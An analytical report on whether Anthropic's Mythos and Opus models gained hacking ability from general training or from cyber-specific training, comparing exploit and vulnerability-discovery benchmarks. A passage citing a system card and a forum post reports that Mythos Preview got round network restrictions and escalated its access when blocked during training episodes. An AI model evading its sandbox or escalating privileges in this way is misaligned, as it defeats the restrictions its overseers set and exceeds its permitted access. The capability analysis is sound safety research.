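Li and colleagues tried something similar by having agents write their own Skills before starting work. The agents then did 8 to 12 points worse than with no Skills, whereas Skills written by people improved the same agents' results by 18 to 25 points. This suggests the human-written Skills contained information the agents couldn't have written themselves. But the comparison is confounded, because agents often didn't open the Skills they had written, and in some runs writing them took time away from the task.

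A better test would need a second model, as similar as possible but not trained on hacking material. Suppose the ordinary model scores 60% with or without the document. The invented scores below show what different results from the second model would suggest.

| Second model alone | Second model with the document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Hacking knowledge doesn't matter for these tasks |
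| 30% | 60% | The ordinary model already knew what the document contains |
| 30% | 30% | The second model lacks technique, or facts missing from the document |

To narrow down the last case, the tester could add the missing facts, up to the level of detail in CyberGym's patches, and see whether the score changes. Both models should also attempt the tasks with irrelevant text of the same length. Otherwise, a useful document that also distracts the agent could seem to add nothing.

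## Claude Mythos Preview: a by-product or a trained skill?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before models of similar ability became common. Anthropic attributed the hacking ability to general improvement, while some outsiders suspected that the company had trained for it. If Anthropic is right, developers may make a model dangerously good at hacking just by improving its general abilities enough.

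### What Anthropic said

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical post on the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", and added that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

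Even if Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a by-product of improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, it need not come from persistence alone. Of the three, only autonomy is close to persistence. Training on ordinary programming could have given the model real exploit technique, which would count as cyber skill even though it was a by-product.

The claim is also narrower than some retellings of it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all, which Carlini and colleagues didn't write. Their sentence would arguably still be true of a model that had practised finding and patching flaws, as long as nobody had set out to teach it to attack.

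In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Anthropic called its earlier models' hacking skills "byproducts" of general development, but said that a small team had deliberately improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 at finding and patching vulnerabilities. The team avoided advanced exploitation and malware. By January 2026, Anthropic had also posted a job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, for a "Cybersecurity RL" team, whose new staff would build reinforcement learning environments for defensive security and put their work into production training runs. Neither document mentions Mythos Preview, so they show that Anthropic had the people and methods for security training, but not whether this model received any.

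### How large the jump was

Mythos Preview scored 73% on UK AISI's expert-level CTFs and also did better than earlier models on long attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control network, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network. AISI later tested a newer snapshot of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

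Exploit development changed much more abruptly. The table combines results from Carlini and colleagues with results Cheng and colleagues published in May.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the intended flaw (898 tasks) | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited as far as running any code (of 41) | 0 | 21 |
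| Full hijacks of open-source programs (about 7,000 starting points) | 0 | 10 |

ExploitGym is a successor to CyberGym that requires a working exploit rather than a crash. Its testers gave each model two hours per task and switched off some common defences that ExploitBench leaves on.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the Firefox test gives a model five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, whichever crash the run started from, so a model that can exploit those two can succeed nearly everywhere. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the two versions of the test, it used four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

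Memory of published exploits doesn't explain the results well either. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks against smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain), all reported after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. On ExploitBench, it wrote a nearly deterministic exploit for a Chrome flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's two developers, had discussed the same approach with a public exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Carrying out such a plan takes persistence, but also the technical skill to choose it and make it work.

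### Millidge's rival account

Four days after the announcement, Beren Millidge suggested in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to undergo serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Millidge, who works on training language models, calls this "highly speculative" and says he has no inside information.

Millidge argues that hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning. A developer has to score millions of attempts, which is only practical if a computer can check them. Checking that an attack worked is far easier than inventing one, and there is an enormous supply of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had the sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) and scaffolds from training models to program, and Millidge guesses that it could have converted its own safety tests for hacking into training tasks.

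He also explains why this might have worked so suddenly. A model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward, so it learns nothing. By 2026, Anthropic's models could program well enough to succeed occasionally at hacking, and training could build on those successes. In his account, the effects of general training and hacking training multiply, as in the invented table of scores at the start.

Millidge also points to the pattern of the model's scores, which rose hugely in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other subjects. In his experience, larger models improve modestly across many subjects, and a steep rise in one skill usually comes from training aimed at it.

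Checkable rewards aren't sufficient, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss directly on hacking tasks with reinforcement learning and it barely improved. Millidge could answer that gpt-oss wasn't yet good enough to learn from this training, or that 264 capture-the-flag challenges were too few. The results could also have a more general cause. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that developers had regained the ability to make models larger, and that size and the passage of time together explain the results.

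General ability did rise unusually fast. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. On Anthropic's own index of general capability, progress in the period leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the start date chosen for that period. Part of the model's lead in hacking therefore comes from general ability rather than cyber skill.

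Millidge predicted that existing open-weight models could reach similar hacking ability with similar training, and that this would probably happen within a year, by April 2027. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it in July 2026. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because nobody outside Moonshot AI knows how much hacking practice Kimi K3 had.

### What each account predicts

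If general training produced the jump, tasks close to hacking, such as programming, should have improved about as much as hacking did. Domain training should instead have improved exploitation more than programming.

The last column of the table below compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than percentage points, because going from 90% to 95% is harder than going from 50% to 55%. All scores except those on ExploitGym come from the system card.

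| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions | 40.0% | 56.8% | 2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 65.4% | 82.0% | 2.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to software | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws | 67% | 83% | 2.4 |
| ExploitGym | Developing exploits | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |
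| USAMO 2026 | Mathematical proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 |

Skill at reproducing known flaws improved at about the same rate as programming, as Anthropic's account predicts, but skill at developing exploits improved several times faster, as Millidge's account predicts.

The last row shows that Mythos Preview's score on USAMO, the American high-school mathematics olympiad, rose more steeply than its score on ExploitGym. The USAMO problems were set after the model's training data ended. Hacking practice is very unlikely to explain this rise. Anthropic may have trained the model heavily on mathematics too, and the factor of 55 is very rough because it rests on only six problems. Still, hacking was evidently not the only subject in which this model improved steeply.

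Exploitation scores might also be expected to rise faster than programming scores even if general training caused all the improvement, because an exploit usually requires several steps to succeed in a row. Suppose it takes ten equally hard steps, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds on 1.7% of tasks gets each step right 66% of the time, and one that succeeds on 17.5% gets each step right 84% of the time. The odds of getting a single step right have then risen by a factor of 2.7, about the same as in programming. The number of steps is invented, and real steps are not equally hard, but the example shows that a twelvefold rise in the odds of a successful exploit doesn't need a special cause.

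The Firefox result is harder to explain this way. If an exploit took ten steps, raising the overall success rate from under 1% to roughly 72% (181 of 250 attempts) would require the success rate per step to rise from about 62% to 97%, which multiplies the odds of success at each step by nearly 20. A more natural explanation is that the model learned to exploit the two bugs that nearly every run relied on.

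ExploitBench hints at the same conclusion. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the V8 sandbox, which stopped nearly all the public models. If its advantage were spread evenly across the stages, the other models would have got through a little more often, so they again seem to lack a particular technique, although the sandbox may simply be by far the hardest stage. The scores don't show whether Mythos Preview learned the technique from security tasks or from a great deal of low-level programming.

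### Discovery and exploitation in Epoch AI's review

In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on vulnerability discovery and exploit development separately. It found a clear leap in exploit development, the skill tested by most of the benchmarks behind its estimate of a 7-month lead. It found Mythos Preview very capable at discovery, but could not say how much better the model was than earlier ones.

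Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching.

Older models were good at finding security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code, with standard tools and no specialised instructions. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which says small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. That is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw someone has already located is easier than finding one.

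The most telling case is curl, a widely used library for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. But such heavily searched code may have little left to find, so even a much better model could look ordinary on it.

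Anthropic's tests on open-source programs measured both parts of an attack in one experiment: crashing a program and fully hijacking it. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Full hijacks rose from none to ten.

Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Some of this probably comes from its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

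This split could support either side of the dispute. If Anthropic kept advanced exploitation out of Mythos Preview's training, as it had with Sonnet 4.5, the largest gain came in a skill it left out, which would be good evidence for a by-product, perhaps of defensive training. If Anthropic had dropped that policy, a leap in exploitation would be expected. Epoch AI also notes that no public benchmark for discovery still leaves the best models room to improve, so a leap in that skill would be harder to see.

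### Practice on its own training environments

Another suggestion falls between the two accounts. The LessWrong post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* argues that the model may have practised hacking, without anyone intending it to, by breaking the rules of its training environments.

According to the system card, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training records and found that the model had got round network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes to download data that gave it a shortcut. In about 0.2% of episodes, it had escalated its access when something blocked it. If training ran to 100 million episodes, which is the forum writer's rough guess, those rates amount to about 10,000 and 200,000 episodes. Training would have reinforced the skills used in any shortcut that earned a reward.

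The writer is about 70% confident in this explanation, and more confident that Anthropic shouldn't say it didn't explicitly train the capabilities, given how much hacking the model did in training. The second claim seems too strong, because rewarding a skill by accident isn't explicit training, though it does make the term "by-product" less reassuring.

Commenters raised better objections. One doubted that the model would learn more from its sandbox than from ordinary hacking exercises, and pointed out that rewards for cheating could make a model more likely to try hacking without making it better at hacking. Another thought that the sandboxes had too narrow a range of targets. A commenter who appears to work at Anthropic said that, as far as the company knows, the model never got out of its sandbox and into Anthropic's own systems.

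The most serious problem with accidental practice as an explanation is the range of targets. Mythos Preview's largest gains came in tasks such as corrupting a browser engine's memory, and Anthropic describes nothing of that kind from training. Accidental practice could have helped with cyber ranges, where an attacker often needs to get around permissions, but it is an unlikely source of browser exploits. The rates would be more informative if Anthropic broke them down by stage of training. A rising rate would suggest that the model was learning from its successes, but the published averages don't show whether the rate rose or fell.

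### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic describes the model's training data in a few general sentences. The data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and "substantial post-training" followed. Anthropic does not list the reinforcement learning tasks or say how many involved security. It attributes the jump in general ability to particular advances by its human researchers. It says the details are too sensitive to publish, but it gave external reviewers more information.

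To settle the question, an outsider would need to know which training tasks involved security and whether those tasks rewarded working attacks. Hacking scores from before and after those tasks would help even more, because they would show when the ability appeared. In April there was no similar model trained without security tasks to compare with Mythos Preview, though Anthropic has since trained some models without such tasks.

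Anthropic made some of its claims about results checkable. For vulnerabilities it could not yet disclose, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of the documents describing them, so readers can later confirm that Anthropic had those documents in April. This guards against invented results, but it can't show how the model learned to produce its results.

Schneier (2026) points out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic chose which findings to show. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but outsiders can't tell how typical those reports were without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. He adds that language models do best on material resembling their training data, which includes widely used open-source software. Most of the successes Anthropic published are in such software. If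 Mythos Preview does much worse on obscure industrial or in-house systems, familiarity with the code explains some of the success that both Anthropic and Millidge attribute to training in a skill.

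## Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5: leaving cyber training out

After Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to steer the training of several models away from hacking. With Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, it tried to lower hacking ability without lowering other abilities. Anthropic says it then left security tasks out of the training of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, and Claude Opus 5, released in July. Opus 5 is the most informative of these models because it comes close to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model that summer, in most other subjects. Comparing the two models' hacking ability gives the best available estimate of how much of that ability develops without training for it.

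### Opus 4.7: trying to lower one ability

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving other abilities alone. A developer could attempt this by filtering out text about hacking, dropping hacking tasks, or training the model away from successful attacks.

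Opus 4.7 seems to have improved on Opus 4.6 in other abilities but not in hacking. It reproduced 73.1% of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported a large improvement in coding and a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged the model similar to its predecessor at hacking and ahead in general capabilities.

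The CyberGym comparison depends on which Opus 4.6 score is used, since Anthropic first reported 67% and later 73.8%. Opus 4.7 scored six points above the older figure. The later figure is probably fairer because it dates from about the same time as Opus 4.7's own score. Opus 4.7 falls below it by only about ten of the 1,507 tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The exploit development results can't show a reduction either, because Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded to begin with. It produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, while Opus 4.7 produced a working exploit in 1.2% of its trials.

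Anthropic would need a second Opus 4.7, trained the same way but without those efforts, to find out whether they had worked. If they did work, the effect didn't last long. About six weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of CyberGym's flaws and wrote a full Firefox exploit in 8.8% of trials.

### What Anthropic disclosed about each model

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. The table shows the information about security training from the sections on training and on cyber capability.

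| Model | Date in 2026 | Statement about cyber training |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | None |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | None |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | "did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks" |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None |

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks of any kind, and attributes any hacking skill the model has to "general improvements in capability". This is a stronger statement than the one it made about Mythos Preview in April, which did not rule out training the model to find and patch flaws.

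SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* leaves out some of this. It reports that Anthropic avoided training the model directly on *offensive* cyber tasks, which would still allow training on defensive ones.

Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos 5 in the same general terms as for Mythos Preview, and does not say whether it included security tasks. Three weeks later, it explicitly denied that Sonnet 5 was trained on such tasks. The lack of a similar denial for Mythos 5 does not establish that it had cyber training, because Anthropic made no denial for Opus 4.8 either, and that model was poor at writing exploits. Anthropic may have only started making the statement in late June. Any comparison that treats Mythos 5 as the model with cyber training therefore rests on an assumption.

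### Sonnet 5 moved in two directions

Sonnet 5 is smaller than Opus 5 and much weaker at hacking. Leaving out security tasks didn't affect all of its hacking skills in the same way. Anthropic found that it did better than its predecessor on most hacking tests but much worse on one.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a crash | 31.6% | 54.5% |
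| Firefox: partial exploits (of 250 trials) | 22 | 33 |
| Firefox: full exploits (of 250 trials) | 0 | 0 |
| ExploitBench: capabilities reached, on average (of 16) | 3.07 | 4.18 |

The drop on CyberGym is far too large to be chance. One possible cause is the change in training. If Sonnet 4.6 was trained to find and patch flaws, as Sonnet 4.5 was, and Sonnet 5 was not, we would expect Sonnet 5 to be worse at reproducing flaws.

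The OSS-Fuzz result counts against that explanation, because OSS-Fuzz also tests whether a model can make a program crash, and Sonnet 5 improved by 23 points on it. Anthropic marks some of its OSS-Fuzz results as coming from an older scaffold, so part of the gain may come from better software around the model. Refusals may also have lowered Sonnet 5's CyberGym score, if the wording of the tasks sounded like an attack. In separate tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused harmless ones more often.

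### Opus 5 against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on five hacking benchmarks, with its blocking safeguards switched off.

In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw without any hint about what might be wrong. Google's project of the same name feeds random input to widely used open-source programs until they crash, a technique called fuzzing. Anthropic gives the model one of about 830 entry points where such input goes in. Any memory-safety crash earns 0.2 points. A model scores higher if it turns the crash into something an attacker could use, from 0.4 for writing outside the permitted memory to 1.0 for taking over the program's execution.

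In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes that Opus 4.6 found, so it doesn't have to find any itself. It must choose a promising crash and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets half marks for controlling a register, a small storage location inside the processor, and full marks for a working exploit.

On ExploitBench, each model makes 410 runs at the 41 Chrome flaws. The counts below are the number of runs, not flaws, in which the model achieved arbitrary code execution.

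Irregular based the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench on real incidents. It designed them to test whether a model can coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from errors in a network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of these scenarios.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a crash or better | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
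| OSS-Fuzz: full takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: register control or better (of 250 trials) | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: full exploits (of 250 trials) | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits (of 410 runs) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

On ExploitGym, the fifth benchmark, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as far better than Opus 4.8 and approaching Mythos 5 when each has two hours per task. But each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so a model that judged leniently could have raised its score.

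Anthropic has published two conflicting figures for the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 finds a crash. The figure is 38.5% in the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but 61.5% in the cards for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The two add up to 100%, so somebody probably swapped successes and failures. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because Anthropic ranks Opus 4.8 slightly above Sonnet 5 on this test, and Sonnet 5 found crashes on 54.5% of targets.

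Opus 5 finds crashes about as often as Mythos 5 but takes over fewer programs. The gap in takeovers is uncertain because the numbers are small. If the models were equally good at taking over programs, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur in about one in twenty comparisons.

The Firefox results show more clearly that Opus 5 falls behind Mythos 5 mainly in finishing the exploit. Among trials that reached at least register control, Opus 4.8 went on to a full exploit in 22 of 172 (13%), Opus 5 in 131 of 218 (60%), and Mythos 5 in 221 of 225 (98%). The three models differed much less in reaching register control.

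Anthropic takes the high rate of partial success as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. That reading is doubtful, because the model is given the crashes at the start and controlling a register is an early stage of exploitation. The first row is the only direct evidence about discovery in the table.

### Telling the model to keep trying

ExploitBench also includes a small experiment on persistence. In half of the runs, if the model stops before using its 300 turns and hasn't reached a full exploit, the scaffold prompts it to keep trying. Comparing these runs with the other half, where the scaffold doesn't intervene, shows how much the model loses by stopping early.

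| Model | Capabilities reached when left alone (of 16) | When told to keep trying |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.02 | 5.45 |
| Mythos Preview | 9.55 | 9.90 |
| Opus 5 | 9.62 | 10.14 |
| Mythos 5 | 10.44 | 10.75 |

Encouragement added at most about half a capability to any model. Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 4.6 capabilities, and this lead was almost the same with or without encouragement, so giving up too soon was evidently not why Opus 4.8 failed.

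Opus 5's shortfall against Mythos 5 shrank from 0.82 to 0.61 capabilities when both models received a message encouraging them to keep trying, so giving up may account for a little of it. The change is too small to be sure of. The experiment also leaves out most of what persistence involves, because such a message doesn't help a model notice that it has misread the memory layout or go back to the step where it went wrong.

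The table is also relevant to the April dispute over Mythos Preview. Opus 5 reached slightly more capabilities than Mythos Preview in both kinds of run, without deliberate security training. A developer can therefore reach that level on ExploitBench without trying to, however Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview did better on two other tests. It wrote full Firefox exploits in 70.8% of trials, against 52.4% for Opus 5, and took control of 12 programs in OSS-Fuzz, against 4 for Opus 5.

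### Attacks on whole networks

UK AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic reproduces its findings. Opus 5 completed one of the ranges, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The institute also used a newer range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed all 23 steps. Opus 5 reached step 22, one further than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but it completed fewer steps on average than either. On Cooling Tower, the industrial control network, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview.

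UK AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they have access. The test networks contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Attacking them takes less of the delicate work on memory that stopped Opus 5 in many of the Firefox trials. So far this fits a simple explanation, that general training supplies persistence and Opus 5 lacks only exploit technique.

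The CyScenarioBench results don't fit that account. Irregular designed the benchmark to catch agents that lose track of what they're doing or pursue dead ends, yet Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 by 13 points. Perhaps mistakes lower a model's score in the scenarios with active monitoring but not on UK AISI's ranges, where nobody acts on the alarms. Or Mythos 5 may be better at long tasks in general. With only nine scenarios, a lead on two or three could also produce most of the gap.

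### The missing model

Ideally, Anthropic would have trained two versions of Mythos 5 that differed only in whether they practised security tasks. The table shows how far the published results are from that experiment, assuming that Mythos 5 did practise security tasks.

| General strength | Without deliberate cyber training | With cyber training |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5's | **Opus 5:** crashes on 79.4% of OSS-Fuzz targets, 131 Firefox exploits, 99 ExploitBench exploits | No such model |
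| Mythos 5's | **Missing: a Mythos 5 without cyber training** | **Mythos 5 (assumed):** crashes on 80.0% of targets, 221 Firefox exploits, 132 ExploitBench exploits |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are in diagonally opposite cells of the table, so they may differ in both general strength and cyber training. The missing model would have Mythos 5's general strength without the cyber training. Cyber training would explain the whole difference in scores if that model scored the same as Opus 5, and none of it if that model scored the same as Mythos 5.

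On the Firefox test, a version of Mythos 5 without cyber training would produce between 131 exploits (Opus 5's count) and 221 (Mythos 5's), assuming it would do at least as well as Opus 5 and cyber training doesn't make a model worse. Cyber training would then account for between 0 and 90 of Mythos 5's exploits. No result in the system cards narrows that range much.

### What share arrived without targeted training?

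A rough estimate is still possible if we take Opus 4.8 as the starting point and ask how much of the distance to Mythos 5 Opus 5 covered:

share = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8).

| Ability | Test | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | OSS-Fuzz, any crash | (79.4 − 61.5) / (80.0 − 61.5) = 17.9 / 18.5 | 97% |
| Exploitation | ExploitBench, full exploits | (99 − 2) / (132 − 2) = 97 / 130 | 75% |
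| Exploitation | Firefox, full exploits | (131 − 22) / (221 − 22) = 109 / 199 | 55% |
| Exploitation | OSS-Fuzz, full takeovers | (4 − 0) / (13 − 0) | 31% |
| Long attacks | CyScenarioBench | (33.7 − 24.4) / (47.0 − 24.4) = 9.3 / 22.6 | 41% |

Nearly all of the gain in discovery came without targeted cyber training, as did between a third and three quarters of the gain in exploitation. The dispute over Opus 4.8's OSS-Fuzz score barely affects the share for discovery. If its true score was 38.5%, that share rises from 97% to 99%, although the gain itself more than doubles.

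The figure for discovery is less precise than it looks, because the models may be near the highest score the test allows. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored within about three points of one another, with Mythos Preview finding crashes on 76.7% of the targets. If roughly a fifth of the targets are out of reach for reasons that have little to do with skill, Mythos 5 could be much better at finding flaws than Opus 5 and still score the same. CyberGym can't resolve this, since Anthropic dropped it for Opus 5, saying the best models had reached its limit.

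For exploitation, the answer depends on both the test and the scale. Switching to log odds, which give more weight to the first few successes, raises the share of the distance Opus 5 covered from 75% to 91% on ExploitBench, but only from 55% to 56% on Firefox.

 

The hacking ability gained without targeted training also can't all be credited to persistence. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in coding with tools, operating a computer and long office tasks. All three need persistence, but getting better at programming also adds some hacking skill.

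### Is Mythos 5 simply a stronger model?

The estimate attributes the rest of the gap to cyber training, but Mythos 5 may just be the better model overall. The evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic rates the two as comparable at AI research, and Opus 5 is ahead on some benchmarks. But Anthropic doesn't consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and it sells Opus 5 at half the price.

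Test results in biology suggest that benchmarks can miss a difference of this kind. Opus 5 matched and sometimes slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in that field. If Mythos 5 has an advantage that appears only on the hardest problems, that could explain the gap in exploitation even if cyber training played no part.

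Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, gives both explanations some weight. He argues that most tasks don't need a model of Mythos 5's class, and that Opus 5 falls short in cyber offence and biological threats "in part by avoiding relevant training". We can't tell from the published scores how much of the shortfall comes from avoiding that training.

A fairer comparison would use work that resembles exploit development but has nothing to do with security, such as finding a bug in a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions). This work also takes a long chain of exact steps and low-level knowledge of memory. If Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by as much there as it does on Firefox, general strength would be the more likely cause of its Firefox lead, while equal results would make cyber training look more important.

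Opus 4.8 may also be an unusually weak baseline. Anthropic tried to reduce hacking ability in Opus 4.7, and if it continued those efforts with Opus 4.8, that model was worse at hacking than models of its general ability normally are. Some of Opus 5's gain would then come from ending those efforts, and the share credited to general improvement would be too high.

### What "cybersecurity tasks" leaves in

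Anthropic doesn't define a cybersecurity task, and the boundary with ordinary programming is blurred. Finding out why a program writes past the end of a block of memory is a normal debugging job, but it is also the first step in many exploits. Large collections of software contain thousands of security fixes, so a model trained to fix bugs in them will be trained on some of those fixes even if nobody selected them for security. Anthropic allows for this by using the word "deliberately" in its statement.

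The statement also applies only to tasks, not to the text Opus 5 was trained on. Anthropic describes cleaning and filtering that text, but doesn't mention removing material about hacking, so Opus 5 could have read textbooks on exploitation, public reports of flaws and published exploits. Its training data run to May 2026, after Mozilla had repaired the Firefox flaws in the test. Opus 5 therefore seems to have missed only some of the practice in hacking, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models without most of the relevant biology text.

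Opus 5 could also have learned hacking technique from other models, since its training data include synthetic text that other models generated. If some of that text showed a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview working through low-level code, Opus 5 may have picked up habits that are useful for exploits. This is only a possibility, because Anthropic doesn't name the models. If it did happen, a developer could leave hacking tasks out of one model's training and still pass on skills from another model.

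These routes would make the table's shares for general improvement too high, since some of the skill gained without targeted training would still be cyber skill. The shares could instead be too low if Opus 5 was sometimes unwilling to write exploits. Turning off the blocking safeguards doesn't remove reluctance learned in training, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. Counting refusals in the Firefox trials would show whether reluctance lowered its score.

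Despite these doubts, the rise in full exploits on ExploitBench is hard to dismiss. Opus 4.8 produced 2 in 410 runs and Opus 5 produced 99. Anthropic reports no deliberate security training behind that rise. Whatever mix of persistence, programming skill and incidental exposure caused it, a company can't assume its next model will be bad at exploits just because it left hacking exercises out of training.

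### Mythos 5.1 and the models after it

Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, widened the gap again. Anthropic found that it wrote many more exploits than Mythos 5 but found crashes no more often.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a crash or better | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full takeovers | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: full exploits (of 250 trials) | 131 | 221 | 245 |
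| ExploitBench: full exploits (of 410 runs) | 99 | 132 | 222 |

The flat first row is another reason to suspect that the discovery test has a ceiling near 80%. A model that improved so much at exploitation, and at most other work, probably made at least some progress in finding flaws.

When the gain in exploitation is measured up to Mythos 5.1, Opus 5's share falls to 44% (97/220) on ExploitBench, 49% (109/223) on Firefox and 24% (4/17) on OSS-Fuzz takeovers. Opus 5 hasn't changed, so each share applies only to the pair of models it was calculated from.

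The rise from 132 to 222 exploits also doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 had more security training, because its general abilities improved too. On programming benchmarks, it matched or beat Fable 5 at about half the cost per task. METR, which tested the model before its release, found that, like other leading models, it was especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of objective feedback. Exploit development fits that description closely, because an exploit either takes control of the program or fails. METR found the model weaker at tasks that required judgement.

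Encouragement helped Mythos 5.1 more than the earlier models. On ExploitBench, the model reached 11.80 of the 16 capabilities without encouragement and 12.61 when told to keep trying. The gain of 0.81 is still small, but it may mean that a model with more technique gains more from persisting, as in the invented table of scores at the start.

Anthropic's newer models don't yet provide the missing comparison. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a difference between their hacking scores would reflect their safeguards, not their training. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 would repeat the diagonal comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 with newer models, and would be more useful only if Anthropic disclosed which security tasks each of the newer models was trained on.

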